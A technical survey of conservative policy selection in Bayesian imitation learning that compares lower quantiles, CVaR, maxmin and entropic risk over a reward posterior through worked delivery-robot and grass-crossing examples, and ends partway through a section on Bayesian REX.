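# Conservative policies from a reward posterior: lower quantiles and conditional value at risk in Bayesian imitation learning

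## Learning from demonstrations when the reward stays uncertain

In imitation learning, an agent learns how to behave from demonstrations, usually by a person, instead of from a goal that a programmer has written down. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function, a rule that scores what happens at each step, and then looks for behaviour that scores well. Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, so Bayesian IRL produces a probability distribution over them, called the reward posterior, where older methods produced a single best guess. A conservative policy still does acceptably when the true reward lies in the unfavourable part of that distribution. Researchers have taken two measures of the unfavourable part from finance: a lower quantile, also called value at risk (VaR), and the average of the outcomes in the tail, called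 conditional value at risk (CVaR).

### The decision problem

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward after t steps multiplied by γ^t.

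Suppose a trainer steers a delivery robot through one wing of a building, where every floor is tile, always taking the shortest route to the charging dock. The robot then starts work in a second wing, where it can reach the dock in four steps over tile, or in two steps if the first lands on rubber. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The step onto rubber has an unknown reward m, and the demonstrations give no evidence about m because the first wing had no rubber. The tile route has a return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about −3.44, and the shortcut has a return of m − 0.9. If rubber is just another floor, m is −1 and the shortcut is better, with a return of −1.9. If rubber ruins the wheels and m is −10, the shortcut is worse, with a return of −10.9.

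### Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

More demonstrations of the same kind would not remove the uncertainty about the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Along with many others, this set always contains the function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it.

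Some of this multiplicity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes this ambiguity through the transformations of a reward function that leave the data unchanged. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change which policies are optimal, and neither does potential shaping, which replaces R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state (zero at terminal states). By the paper's criterion, ambiguity is harmless if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

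The compatible functions can also differ in which states they reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state example in which the expert's action in one state leads at random to any of three states. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the expert's behavior. An agent that stays in that MDP and copies the expert doesn't need to know which reward is right, but the ambiguity becomes a problem when the agent moves to a new environment. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) traces much of the recent work on the problem to attempts to use a recovered reward function in a new environment, as the delivery robot has to do in the second wing.

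Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a simulated environment called Lavaland. The training map has only dirt, grass and a target, and 5% of the test map is lava. They treat the reward function that a designer wrote for the training map as evidence of what the designer wanted there. Every possible weight on lava produces the same behaviour in training, so the robot learns nothing about lava from that reward function. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) describes a similar case with a physical ground robot. The demonstrators tried to stay off grass, and the posterior was most uncertain about mud. A comparison model gave mud a weight of zero by default and so ranked it above grass. The risk-averse planner avoided mud entirely in two of the test scenarios. It used a map that the robot had collected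 beforehand, which keeps perception errors out of the comparison but makes the task easier than driving live.

### From demonstrations to a posterior

Bayes' rule turns the demonstrations D into a posterior:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R).

The prior P(R) expresses what one believed about the reward beforehand. The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability that the demonstrator would have acted as they did if R were the true reward, and it requires a model of the demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir assume someone who tries to maximise reward, makes mistakes, and follows a policy that does not change over time. Write Q*(s, a) for the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, under R. The demonstrator then picks action a with probability

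P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b, and the likelihood of the whole set of demonstrations is the product of these terms. This is the softmax or "Boltzmann" model. The rationality parameter β governs how reliably the demonstrator finds the better action. With two actions whose values differ by 1, a demonstrator with β = 0 tosses a coin, one with β = 1 chooses the better action 73% of the time, and one with β = 10 slips about once in 22,000 choices.

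In this formula, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the data cannot determine both β and the scale of the rewards. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, set β to 10 and restrict the vector of reward weights to unit length. Potential shaping lowers Q* by Φ(s) for every action in a state, and this shift cancels between the numerator and denominator. A softmax demonstrator's errors therefore give information about how much worse one action is than another, but they cannot reveal Φ, however many are observed.

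In the delivery robot example, no demonstrated state had rubber within reach, so the likelihood of the demonstrations is the same for every value of m. Unless the prior ties m to the rewards of other surfaces, the posterior for m is the same as the prior. The robot's caution about rubber then depends on the probability someone assigned to bad rubber before the first demonstration.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

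The robot's uncertainty about m is epistemic because it comes from lack of knowledge, and asking the owner one question would remove it. A wheel that slips one time in fifty adds aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment and remains even when the reward and the dynamics are fully known. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) call these "parametric" and "internal" uncertainty and separate them with two thought experiments. The first runs the same policy many times in a single MDP, and the spread of the total rewards is aleatoric. The second draws many MDPs from the posterior and averages the policy's total reward over many runs in each, and the spread of these averages is epistemic.

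A quantile or a CVaR can describe either spread, which has caused some confusion because several imitation learning methods use CVaR for the aleatoric one. Santara and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, extended generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to visit states and take actions in the same proportions as the expert. A policy that matches the expert on average may still fail badly now and then, so they added the CVaR of the cost of a trajectory (one run through the environment). Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, look for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those whose trajectory CVaR is no worse than the expert's.

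This is a sensible aim, but it does not address the robot's problem. Both routes in the second wing are deterministic. Under any one value of m, every run along the shortcut costs the same, so its trajectory CVaR equals its expected cost and there is no tail to match. The expert also never encountered rubber, so there is no risk profile there to copy. Because the expert's cost function is hidden, Lacotte and colleagues optimise against the least favourable one in a large class, with a penalty on implausible choices. They therefore treat the unknown reward as a worst case and still take the CVaR over trajectories. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, see no clear way to adapt such methods to risk over reward hypotheses.

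### Three ways to act on a posterior

The oldest approach is to maximise the mean return over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this takes a single planning run. For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward function. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward function therefore also minimises expected policy loss, the shortfall from the best achievable return. This is sufficient for someone who trusts the posterior and is indifferent to risk, but it does not account for how widely returns vary across the posterior. If the probability that rubber is harmful is 10%, the shortcut has a mean return of −2.8 and the detour −3.44, so the robot drives onto the rubber. It switches to the detour only when that probability passes 17%.

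At the other extreme, maxmin apprenticeship learning plans for the worst-case reward function. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the task as a zero-sum game in which the learner picks a policy and an adversary picks the reward function from a set of weighted combinations of known features. The learner maximises its return minus the expert's under the adversary's choice. The method needs no prior to guarantee that, with accurate estimates of the expert's behaviour, the solution is at least as good as the expert under every reward function in the set. The solution can be strictly better when the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. The method also works without an expert, by maximising the worst-case return itself.

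Maximising the worst-case return ignores how probable each reward function is. A robot that does this takes the detour as long as harmful rubber is admissible at all, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who planned for the worst of a set of reward functions sampled from their posterior, concede that such a robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Sampling also makes the robot's caution depend on how many samples are drawn. If harmful rubber has a posterior probability of 0.5%, then 50 samples miss it 78% of the time, and 2,000 samples almost never do. Brown and colleagues similarly object that a linear-programming successor to the maxmin method ignores likelihood, so its adversary may choose a reward function that flatly contradicts the demonstrations.

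Their own 2020 proposal combined CVaR with Bayesian IRL by optimising a tail statistic of the posterior. The objective is λ times the mean return plus (1 − λ) times its CVaR at a confidence level α, so λ = 1 gives the risk-neutral policy and λ = 0 a fully cautious one. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on the application. A car that detects a strange object in the road should treat it as a hazard, while a vacuum cleaner that meets a new floor pattern can risk being wrong. At α = 0.95, the CVaR is the average over the worst 5% of the posterior, which in the robot's case multiplies the weight of an unlikely harm by twenty. With λ = 0, the robot takes the shortcut when the probability of harmful rubber is 0.5% and switches to the detour at just under 0.9%.

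Earlier work had already proposed tail statistics over uncertain MDPs. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe 2010 work on percentiles, including for uncertain rewards, and a 2012 family of criteria that assigns weights to the percentiles of the posterior. Uniform weights give the mean, putting all the weight at the bottom gives maxmin, and equal weights up to a cut-off give CVaR. Brown and colleagues added a method that optimises such a criterion directly in imitation learning. Someone still has to choose α and λ, and the quality of the resulting policy depends on the accuracy of the posterior's tail, which is the part that demonstrations inform least.

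Potential shaping can change which policy maxmin or a tail statistic selects. It adds the same constant to every policy's return under a given hypothesis, but the constant may differ between hypotheses. Suppose the "harmful" hypothesis includes a shaping term that adds 10 to the return of both routes. No demonstration could reveal this term, and the detour is still the better route under that hypothesis. But the shortcut's two possible returns are now −0.9 and −1.9, and the detour's are 6.56 and −3.44, so maxmin switches to the shortcut. The ranking by mean return stays the same because both routes' means rise by the same amount. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect when they shifted the zero point of their features, and concluded that rewards need a reference point. Syed and Schapire provide one by subtracting the expert's return.

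### How offline reinforcement learning differs

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) also learns a policy from a fixed set of records, without further trial and error, and also has to handle situations that the records barely cover. A typical record contains a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. Because the rewards are recorded, the main unknown is the dynamics, meaning how often an action leads to a given state when that action appears only a handful of times in the data. In imitation learning the rewards are missing, and Brown and colleagues take the transition probabilities as known. The uncertainty is epistemic in both cases, so the same three attitudes are available, but some of the mathematics changes. Return is linear in the rewards but nonlinear in the transition probabilities, because an error about one step compounds through all the later ones.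 Planning with the average transition model therefore does not in general maximise the average return, so Ramachandran and Amir's shortcut no longer works. The pure worst case can also become useless because, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note, the standard Dirichlet prior on transition probabilities leaves every next-state distribution possible, however much data has come in.

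## Choosing which part of the posterior to protect against

For a given policy, each reward hypothesis implies one return, so a posterior over rewards gives a distribution over that policy's returns. To compare policies, a cautious agent needs to summarise the bad end of each distribution as a single number. The choice of summary can change which policy the agent prefers, even if the posterior stays the same.

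A navigation task from Javed and colleagues has few enough hypotheses to work through by hand. A simulated robot heads for a goal, and the direct route crosses grass that is probably easy going but may hide mud or holes. Crossing the grass brings a bonus of −500, −40, 0, 40 or 50, with probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the mean is +5. (Their printed reward formula subtracts this quantity, but they describe the crossing as favourable on average, which is true only if it is added.) Suppose the robot can also go round the grass for a known penalty of 20. Ignoring rewards common to both routes, the shortcut's return equals the bonus, and the detour's return is −20 under every hypothesis. A risk-neutral robot takes the shortcut because its mean return is higher.

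### The quantile and the tail average

Write X for a policy's return under a hypothesis drawn from the posterior. The lower quantile, or VaR, at confidence level α is the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α:

VaR_α[X] = sup{x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ α}.

The shortcut returns −40 or more with probability 0.95, so its quantile at α = 0.95 is −40. At α = 0.90 the quantile is 0.

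CVaR is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. At α = 0.95, the worst 5% contains only the −500 hypothesis, so the CVaR is −500. At α = 0.90, half of the worst 10% has a return of −500 and half has a return of −40, so the CVaR is −270.

For a continuous distribution, CVaR equals the average of all returns at or below the quantile. This calculation fails on a finite list of returns, which is what samplers for Bayesian IRL normally produce. At α = 0.95, the returns at or below −40 carry 10% of the probability and average −270, but the correct CVaR is −500. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), trace the error to the probability concentrated exactly at the quantile, and their definition subtracts the excess over 1 − α.

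A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoids the difficulty. They wrote it for financial losses; for returns it becomes

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) },

where (y)₊ is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising σ by one unit adds 1 to the first term and takes away P(X < σ)/(1 − α) through the second. The expression therefore climbs while less than 1 − α of the posterior lies below σ, and falls once more than that does. It peaks at the quantile, where its value is the quantile minus the tail's average shortfall below it, and that difference is the tail average.

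For a finite list of hypotheses, the expression is piecewise linear in σ, with breakpoints at the hypotheses' returns, so only those values of σ need checking. For the shortcut at α = 0.95, σ = −500 gives −500, σ = −40 gives −40 − 20 × 0.05 × 460 = −500, and σ = 0 gives −540. The maximum is −500, and every σ between −500 and −40 attains it. Rockafellar and Uryasev first assumed that the distribution had no jumps, but their follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), covers finite samples and lists of scenarios.

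The soft-robust objective, λ times the mean plus (1 − λ) times the CVaR, gives the shortcut a score of 5λ − 500(1 − λ) at α = 0.95. The detour scores −20 for any λ. The robot therefore takes the shortcut only if 505λ > 480, which requires λ to be above about 0.95. Choosing between the routes at random doesn't help, because the detour's return is certain and so the score of any mixture is the weighted average of the two scores.

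### What a quantile leaves out

If the worst hypothesis were −5,000,000 instead of −500, the shortcut's quantile at α = 0.95 would still be −40, because a quantile marks where the tail begins and doesn't measure how bad the tail is. At α = 0.90 the shortcut's quantile is 0, which leaves out its one-in-ten chance of harm, so a robot that maximises this quantile prefers the shortcut to the detour.

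The quantile also jumps from 0 to −40 just above α = 0.90, and the robot switches to the detour. At exactly 0.95 the quantile is not unique, because the probability of a return at or below x is 5% for every x from −500 up to just short of −40. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, distinguish a lower quantile, here −500, from an upper one, here −40, which the definition above selects. They also show that as the number of draws grows, the sample quantile converges to neither value, while the average of the worst 5% of draws converges to the CVaR. CVaR is also continuous in α. For the shortcut, it moves from −270 at 0.90 through about −328 at 0.92 to −500 at 0.95.

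The more formal objection is that a quantile is not coherent. Coherence is a set of four axioms for risk measures. Stated for returns, a coherent measure M satisfies these conditions:

- M(X) is at least 0 if X is never negative;
- M(X + Y) is at least M(X) + M(Y);
- M(hX) = hM(X) for any h > 0;
- M(X + a) = M(X) + a for any constant a.

The quantile breaks the condition on sums, which finance calls sub-additivity and which expresses the idea that diversifying should not add risk.

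A second patch of grass shows the failure. Suppose its bonus has the same distribution as the first patch's and is independent of it, and the robot tosses a coin to decide which patch to cross. Return is an expectation, so for each pair of bonuses the coin-tossing policy's return is the average of the returns from the two patches. The probability that at least one patch is the −500 kind is now 9.75%, and the quantile at α = 0.95 falls from −40 to −230. The CVaR improves from −500 to about −256, because the two patches are rarely both disastrous. A robot maximising the quantile would therefore commit to one patch, while one maximising CVaR would split its crossings between them. Splitting them is sensible for a robot that makes many trips. On a single trip the coin gives no protection, since each patch has the same 5% probability of being disastrous, and the CVaR improves only because the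 return has already been averaged over the coin toss.

Someone who wants a promise of the form "95% sure to do at least this well" is asking for a quantile, and CVaR measures something else. Acerbi and Tasche take a stricter view. They hold that a measure that breaks the axioms does not measure risk at all, and they compare using one to reading the temperature off a barometer. Whether or not one accepts the condition on sums as part of the definition of risk, it also matters for computation.

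### Why CVaR is easier to optimise

The scaling condition and the condition on sums together make a coherent measure concave, which means that the score of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the scores of its parts. A policy's return under a given hypothesis is linear in its visit frequencies, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The frequencies achievable in a known environment form a convex set. CVaR is therefore a concave function on a convex set, so any local maximum is global. Brown and colleagues use this to find the best policy with a linear programme.

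The quantile lacks this structure. Delage and Mannor (2010) proved in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* that optimising it is NP-hard when the distribution over rewards can take any form. Chen and Bowling add in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* that the result holds even for a short fixed horizon.

Optimising a quantile is difficult because the optimiser has to choose which hypotheses to ignore. With 2,000 equally likely hypotheses and α = 0.95, a policy may do arbitrarily badly under 100 of them without lowering its quantile, and there are more than 10^170 ways to choose those 100. *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario based value at risk* makes the same contrast for portfolios: minimising a sample quantile requires integer programming, which becomes harder as the number of scenarios grows, while minimising CVaR requires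 only a linear programme.

Gaussian rewards are an exception, because the return of any policy is then normally distributed and its quantile is the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Chen and Bowling report that Delage and Mannor solved this case efficiently as a second-order cone programme, a standard kind of convex problem. CVaR has the same form with a larger multiple. At α = 0.95 the multiple is about 1.64 for the quantile and 2.06 for CVaR, so CVaR at 0.95 is the same criterion as a quantile at about 0.98. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that when losses are normal and the expected return is held at a required level, minimising VaR, CVaR or variance gives the same portfolio. The choice between the statistics matters when the tail is lumpy or skewed, as it is for the grass.

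CVaR can also substitute for the quantile at the same α, because it is never higher than that quantile. A policy with a high CVaR therefore has a quantile at least as high. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) lists this substitution among the usual heuristics for VaR problems. According to Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, no other coherent measure that depends only on the distribution gives a tighter lower bound on the quantile. The bound can still be loose, as when the CVaR is −500 and the quantile is −40.

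### CVaR as a limited worst case

CVaR has a second definition, which connects it to maxmin. Let an adversary see the policy and then change the probabilities of the hypotheses from p_i to q_i, with the aim of making the expected return as low as possible. The adversary may not raise any probability by a factor of more than 1/(1 − α):

CVaR_α[X] = min over q of Σ_i q_i x_i, subject to 0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i/(1 − α) and Σ_i q_i = 1.

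This is the dual form, which *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) states for general random returns. At α = 0.95 the cap is 20, exactly enough to raise the probability of the −500 hypothesis from 5% to 100%. At α = 0.90 the cap is 10, so the −500 and −40 hypotheses each get probability one half. For continuous returns, *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives the adversary's best reply, which is to multiply the density at or below the quantile by the cap and set the rest to zero.

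At α = 0 the cap is 1, so the adversary can't change anything and CVaR is the posterior mean. As α approaches 1 the cap disappears, so the adversary can put all the probability on the worst hypothesis and CVaR becomes the maxmin criterion. With a finite list of hypotheses, this happens as soon as 1 − α is no larger than the probability of the worst one. The table shows results for the shortcut as α varies.

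| α | Cap on reweighting | Lower quantile | CVaR | Robot takes the shortcut if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 40 | −38 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0 | −135 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 | −270 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −40 | −500 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −500 | −500 | 0.95 |

λ limits the adversary further. In the soft-robust objective each hypothesis keeps at least λ times its original probability, so the adversary cannot erase the good ones. With α and λ both at 0.95, the −500 hypothesis rises from 5% to 9.75%. The robot on the borderline between the routes is acting as a risk-neutral robot would if it thought disaster about twice as likely.

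Chen and Bowling use sampling to cover nearly the same range from the mean to the worst case. Their k-of-N criterion draws N hypotheses from the posterior, keeps the k that are worst for the policy, and scores the policy on one of those k at random. The criterion equals the mean when k and N are both 1, is close to the worst case when k = 1 and N is large, and is close to CVaR at α = 0.90 when k = 100 and N = 1,000. Even k = 1 and N = 2 can produce considerable caution. The worse of two draws of the shortcut's bonus averages about −31, which is low enough to make the robot take the detour.

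Maxmin is criticized as over-cautious because it ignores probability. Chen and Bowling point out that a distribution with unbounded support, such as a Gaussian, has no worst case to plan for. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how over-caution arises in imitation learning. They let an adversary choose any reward weights whose absolute values sum to 1. The adversary's best choice puts all the weight on the feature whose frequency differs most between the learner and the demonstrator, which often gives a loose bound on performance.

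The reply is that some failures are so bad that a low probability hardly makes them acceptable. Chen and Bowling themselves begin with a medical example, in which the treatment policy that is best on average may fail a substantial minority of patients. Brown and colleagues consider pure CVaR reasonable in driving and medicine, though they warn that even there a car whose policy accounts only for improbable events might never merge onto a busy highway. CVaR caps the weight a hypothesis can receive, so the dispute is then about the size of the cap. At α = 0.95, a hypothesis with a probability of one in ten thousand can receive a weight of at most one in 500. A user who finds that too little has to raise α above 0.9999 or adopt maxmin, and either choice makes the policy depend on whether the sampler produced that hypothesis. The case for maxmin is therefore strongest where someone can list the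 admissible reward functions with confidence but does not trust their probabilities. Where the list itself comes from sampling a posterior, it is hard to see the benefit of discarding the probabilities, as maxmin does.

### The tail of what?

So far we have considered the tail of the return distribution. Some methods instead use one of two other quantities, both of which compare the policy with a reference under the same reward hypothesis.

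Baseline regret is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's. Despite the name, higher is better, so the bad outcomes are in the lower tail. Policy loss is the best achievable return minus the policy's return. Lower is better, so its quantile and CVaR describe the upper tail. If the demonstrator took the detour, the two routes compare as follows.

| Bonus | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 | Mean | Quantile, α = 0.95 | CVaR, α = 0.95 |
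|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, shortcut | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 5 | −40 | −500 |
| Return, detour | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Baseline regret, shortcut | −480 | −20 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 25 | −20 | −480 |
| Baseline regret, detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy loss, shortcut | 480 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 480 |
| Policy loss, detour | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 |

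The mean favours the shortcut by 25 whichever quantity one uses, because each comparison subtracts the same amount from both routes. The detour is better by the quantile of returns, but the shortcut is better by the quantile of policy loss, because a missed bonus of 50 then counts as a loss. CVaR at this level favours the detour whichever quantity one uses, though the margin shrinks from 480 to 410 under policy loss.

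Baseline regret pulls the policy towards the demonstrator. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the regret under hypothesis i is Σ_j w_ij (μ_j − μ_E,j), where w_ij is the weight on feature j, and μ_j and μ_E,j are the discounted frequencies with which the policy and the demonstrator encounter it. Javed and colleagues note that when the two frequencies match for a feature, uncertainty about its weight drops out of the sum. The policy therefore takes on risk only where its frequencies differ from the demonstrator's. A cautious policy can still depart from the demonstrator, and do better, where the posterior is confident.

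Brown and colleagues showed the difference in a small grid world where the single demonstration stayed on white cells. When risk was measured over returns, the fully cautious policy still crossed one red cell, because white cells might be penalized too, making a long detour through them risky. The policy avoided red cells entirely when risk was measured over baseline regret instead.

Brown and Niekum prefer policy loss for judging a policy. It does not depend on the demonstrator being good, and it covers starting states that no demonstration visited. However, computing it requires solving the planning problem separately for each reward hypothesis to find the best achievable return.

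### Shifts and scales

Another reason to prefer a comparison to a raw return is that potential shaping can change which policy a tail statistic of raw returns selects, as the delivery robot example showed. Under each hypothesis, shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return, so the constant cancels in the difference between any two policies. But the tail of raw returns consists of the hypotheses with the lowest returns, and the constant can move a hypothesis into or out of that group.

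Adding 600 to both routes under the −500 hypothesis gives the shortcut a return of 100 and the detour 580. This changes neither the robot's evidence nor its preferences under any hypothesis, and the detour is still better by 480 if the grass is disastrous. But the disastrous hypothesis is no longer in the shortcut's lower tail. At α = 0.95 the shortcut's CVaR is now −40, and the robot takes the shortcut for any λ above 0.44, whereas the threshold was previously 0.95. At α = 0.90 the shortcut's CVaR equals the detour's −20, so the robot takes the shortcut for any positive λ.

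Baseline regret and policy loss both cancel the constant, but neither cancels a change of scale, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number multiplies the regret and the loss by the same number. Dividing all rewards under the disastrous hypothesis by 100 shrinks the shortcut's regret there from −480 to −4.8. The tail at α = 0.95 then moves to the −40 hypothesis, and the robot takes the shortcut for any λ above 0.29. Unlike a shift, a change of scale also changes the means, so the shortcut's mean regret rises from 25 to about 49.

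Brown and Niekum point out that a bound on policy loss is meaningless while the scale of the reward is free, because rescaling can make the loss under a given hypothesis any positive number. They therefore require the absolute reward weights to sum to 1, whereas Brown and colleagues give the weight vector unit length. For example, if one hypothesis rewards a single feature and another spreads its weight equally over four, the single weight is 1 under both conventions, but the four equal weights are a quarter each under the first and a half each under the second. The second convention therefore doubles the losses under the spread-out hypothesis, which makes that hypothesis more likely to fall in the tail.

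Normalising makes the hypotheses comparable by assuming that they all have the same overall stakes. That is doubtful when one hypothesis is that the grass wrecks the robot and another is that the grass slows it down. Where part of the reward is known, it provides a better common scale. In Javed and colleagues' navigation task, the penalty for distance from the goal is the same under all five hypotheses, so the bonus has a definite size in units of distance.

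### Setting α and λ

The level α determines how improbable a hypothesis can be and still dominate the tail. The worst hypothesis, with probability p, fills the tail by itself once 1 − α is p or less. Rockafellar and Uryasev list 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the common choices in finance, and the imitation learning papers mostly use these values. Javed and colleagues found that with α at 0.8 or below, changing λ had little or no effect on what their agents learned to do. That threshold depends on the task. In the shortcut example, a fully cautious robot takes the detour at any α above about 0.36, because one hypothesis is so much worse than the rest.

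The number of samples also limits how high α can usefully be set. With 2,000 samples, the tail at α = 0.99 contains 20 hypotheses. In some of their experiments, Javed and colleagues thinned the posterior to 20 samples and used α = 0.95, so the tail held a single hypothesis and CVaR was the minimum over the sample. Maximizing CVaR in that case is the same as maxmin over 20 random draws.

λ has a plain reading as an exchange rate. The agent gives up one unit of mean return only if the CVaR rises by more than λ/(1 − λ) units. At λ = 0.95 the rate is 19, and at λ = 0.5 it is 1. The detour gives up 25 units of mean to gain 480 of CVaR, a ratio of 19.2, which is where the threshold of about 0.95 comes from. A user who cannot name a rate in advance can compute policies for several values of λ, plot mean against CVaR, and look for the place where further caution becomes expensive. Brown and colleagues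 and Javed and colleagues both draw such curves.

Published values of λ give little guidance. Javed and colleagues report results for λ = 0.8 in a litter-collecting task, 0.15 for a robot arm and 0.3 for an Atari boxing game. They describe the litter and boxing values as the best of those they tried, but judging that requires the true reward, which a user with an uncertain posterior doesn't have. Values near 0 also caused trouble in training. In the navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2. Since λ = 0 makes CVaR the only objective, an exact optimiser would have found a policy with at least as high a CVaR, so this was a failure of the optimiser.

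Javed and colleagues suspected the sharp edge of the tail, where a hypothesis goes from full weight to none as its return crosses the quantile. They tried the entropic risk measure as a smooth alternative:

ERM_η[X] = −(1/η) log E[exp(−ηX)], with η > 0.

The gradient of the entropic risk measure weights each hypothesis in proportion to p_i exp(−η x_i), so the weight rises steadily as the return x_i gets worse. The measure tends to the mean as η approaches 0 and to the worst case as η grows. Its value for the shortcut is about −3 at η = 0.001 and about −210 at η = 0.01, and the robot switches to the detour at roughly η = 0.0024.

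The drawback is that η depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards means halving η to get the same behaviour, whereas α has no units. The entropic measure therefore fails the scaling condition of coherence, and a user has to know the size of the rewards before choosing η. It is also still sensitive to shifts, since adding a constant to one hypothesis changes that hypothesis's weight. Its smoothness did not bring the stability Javed and colleagues wanted, and in their experiments it behaved much like CVaR. The best λ in the litter task was 0.7 instead of 0.8, and in the navigation task the most cautious policies crossed the edge of the grass, while those trained on CVaR stayed off it.

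## Obtaining a reward posterior whose tail can be trusted

The grass example started with five hypotheses and their probabilities. In practice, an inference method has to produce these from demonstrations, and a cautious policy depends on the tail of the posterior, which the method is most likely to get wrong. Errors about individual hypotheses partly cancel in the mean, but CVaR at α = 0.95 gives tail hypotheses up to twenty times their posterior weight, so it can magnify an error in that weight by the same factor.

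### Sampling rewards, with a planning problem at every step

Bayes' rule gives the posterior only up to a constant, and computing the constant would require integrating over every reward function. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this integral by using a random walk. Each step proposes a small change to the current reward function and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the proposed function's posterior density to the current one's, in which the constant cancels. Over a long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the visited points serve as samples from the posterior.

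Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk algorithm walks on a grid of reward vectors and stores the optimal policy for the current vector. At each step, it proposes a neighbouring vector and computes the stored policy's action values under the new rewards. If some action now has a higher value than the policy's choice, the algorithm updates the policy with a few rounds of policy iteration, a standard planning method. It then uses the optimal values Q* to compute the softmax likelihood, and accepts or rejects the proposal.

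Starting from the old policy saves time, but each proposal still requires solving a decision problem. This takes little compute on a small grid. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that where only a deep network can learn the action values, training one easily takes hours, and the walk would need to train thousands.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with N states, a uniform prior and rewards no larger than order 1/N, their walk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps. They regard the limit on rewards as harmless because one can scale the mean reward back up without changing its optimal policy. The limit matters more for a tail statistic, because shrinking the rewards at a fixed β flattens the likelihood. Under the theorem's conditions, the log-likelihood varies by at most a constant, however large N is, so the guarantee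 covers only posteriors within a constant factor of the uniform prior. Raising β sharpens the posterior, but the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially in β.

### Using preferences to avoid planning

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid the planning problem by asking for different data. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), takes demonstrations of varying quality together with judgements about which of two is better. Write R(τ) for the sum of rewards along a trajectory τ. The probability that the judge prefers trajectory j to trajectory i is

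P(j preferred to i | R) = exp(β R(τ_j)) / (exp(β R(τ_i)) + exp(β R(τ_j))).

Q* does not appear in this formula. To evaluate a proposed reward function, the algorithm only adds up rewards along trajectories it already has.

For Atari games, the researchers first trained a network to compress the screen into 64 features φ(s). The training tasks included predicting which action led from one state to the next, estimating how many steps separate two states, reconstructing the image and ranking the demonstrations. They then froze everything except the last layer, so that the reward is w·φ(s) and only the weights w vary. Each trajectory's features have to be summed only once, and evaluating each proposed w then takes a few multiplications. With 66 preferences, they drew 100,000 reward functions on a laptop in about five minutes. They estimated that standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten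 hours of GPU training for a single sample.

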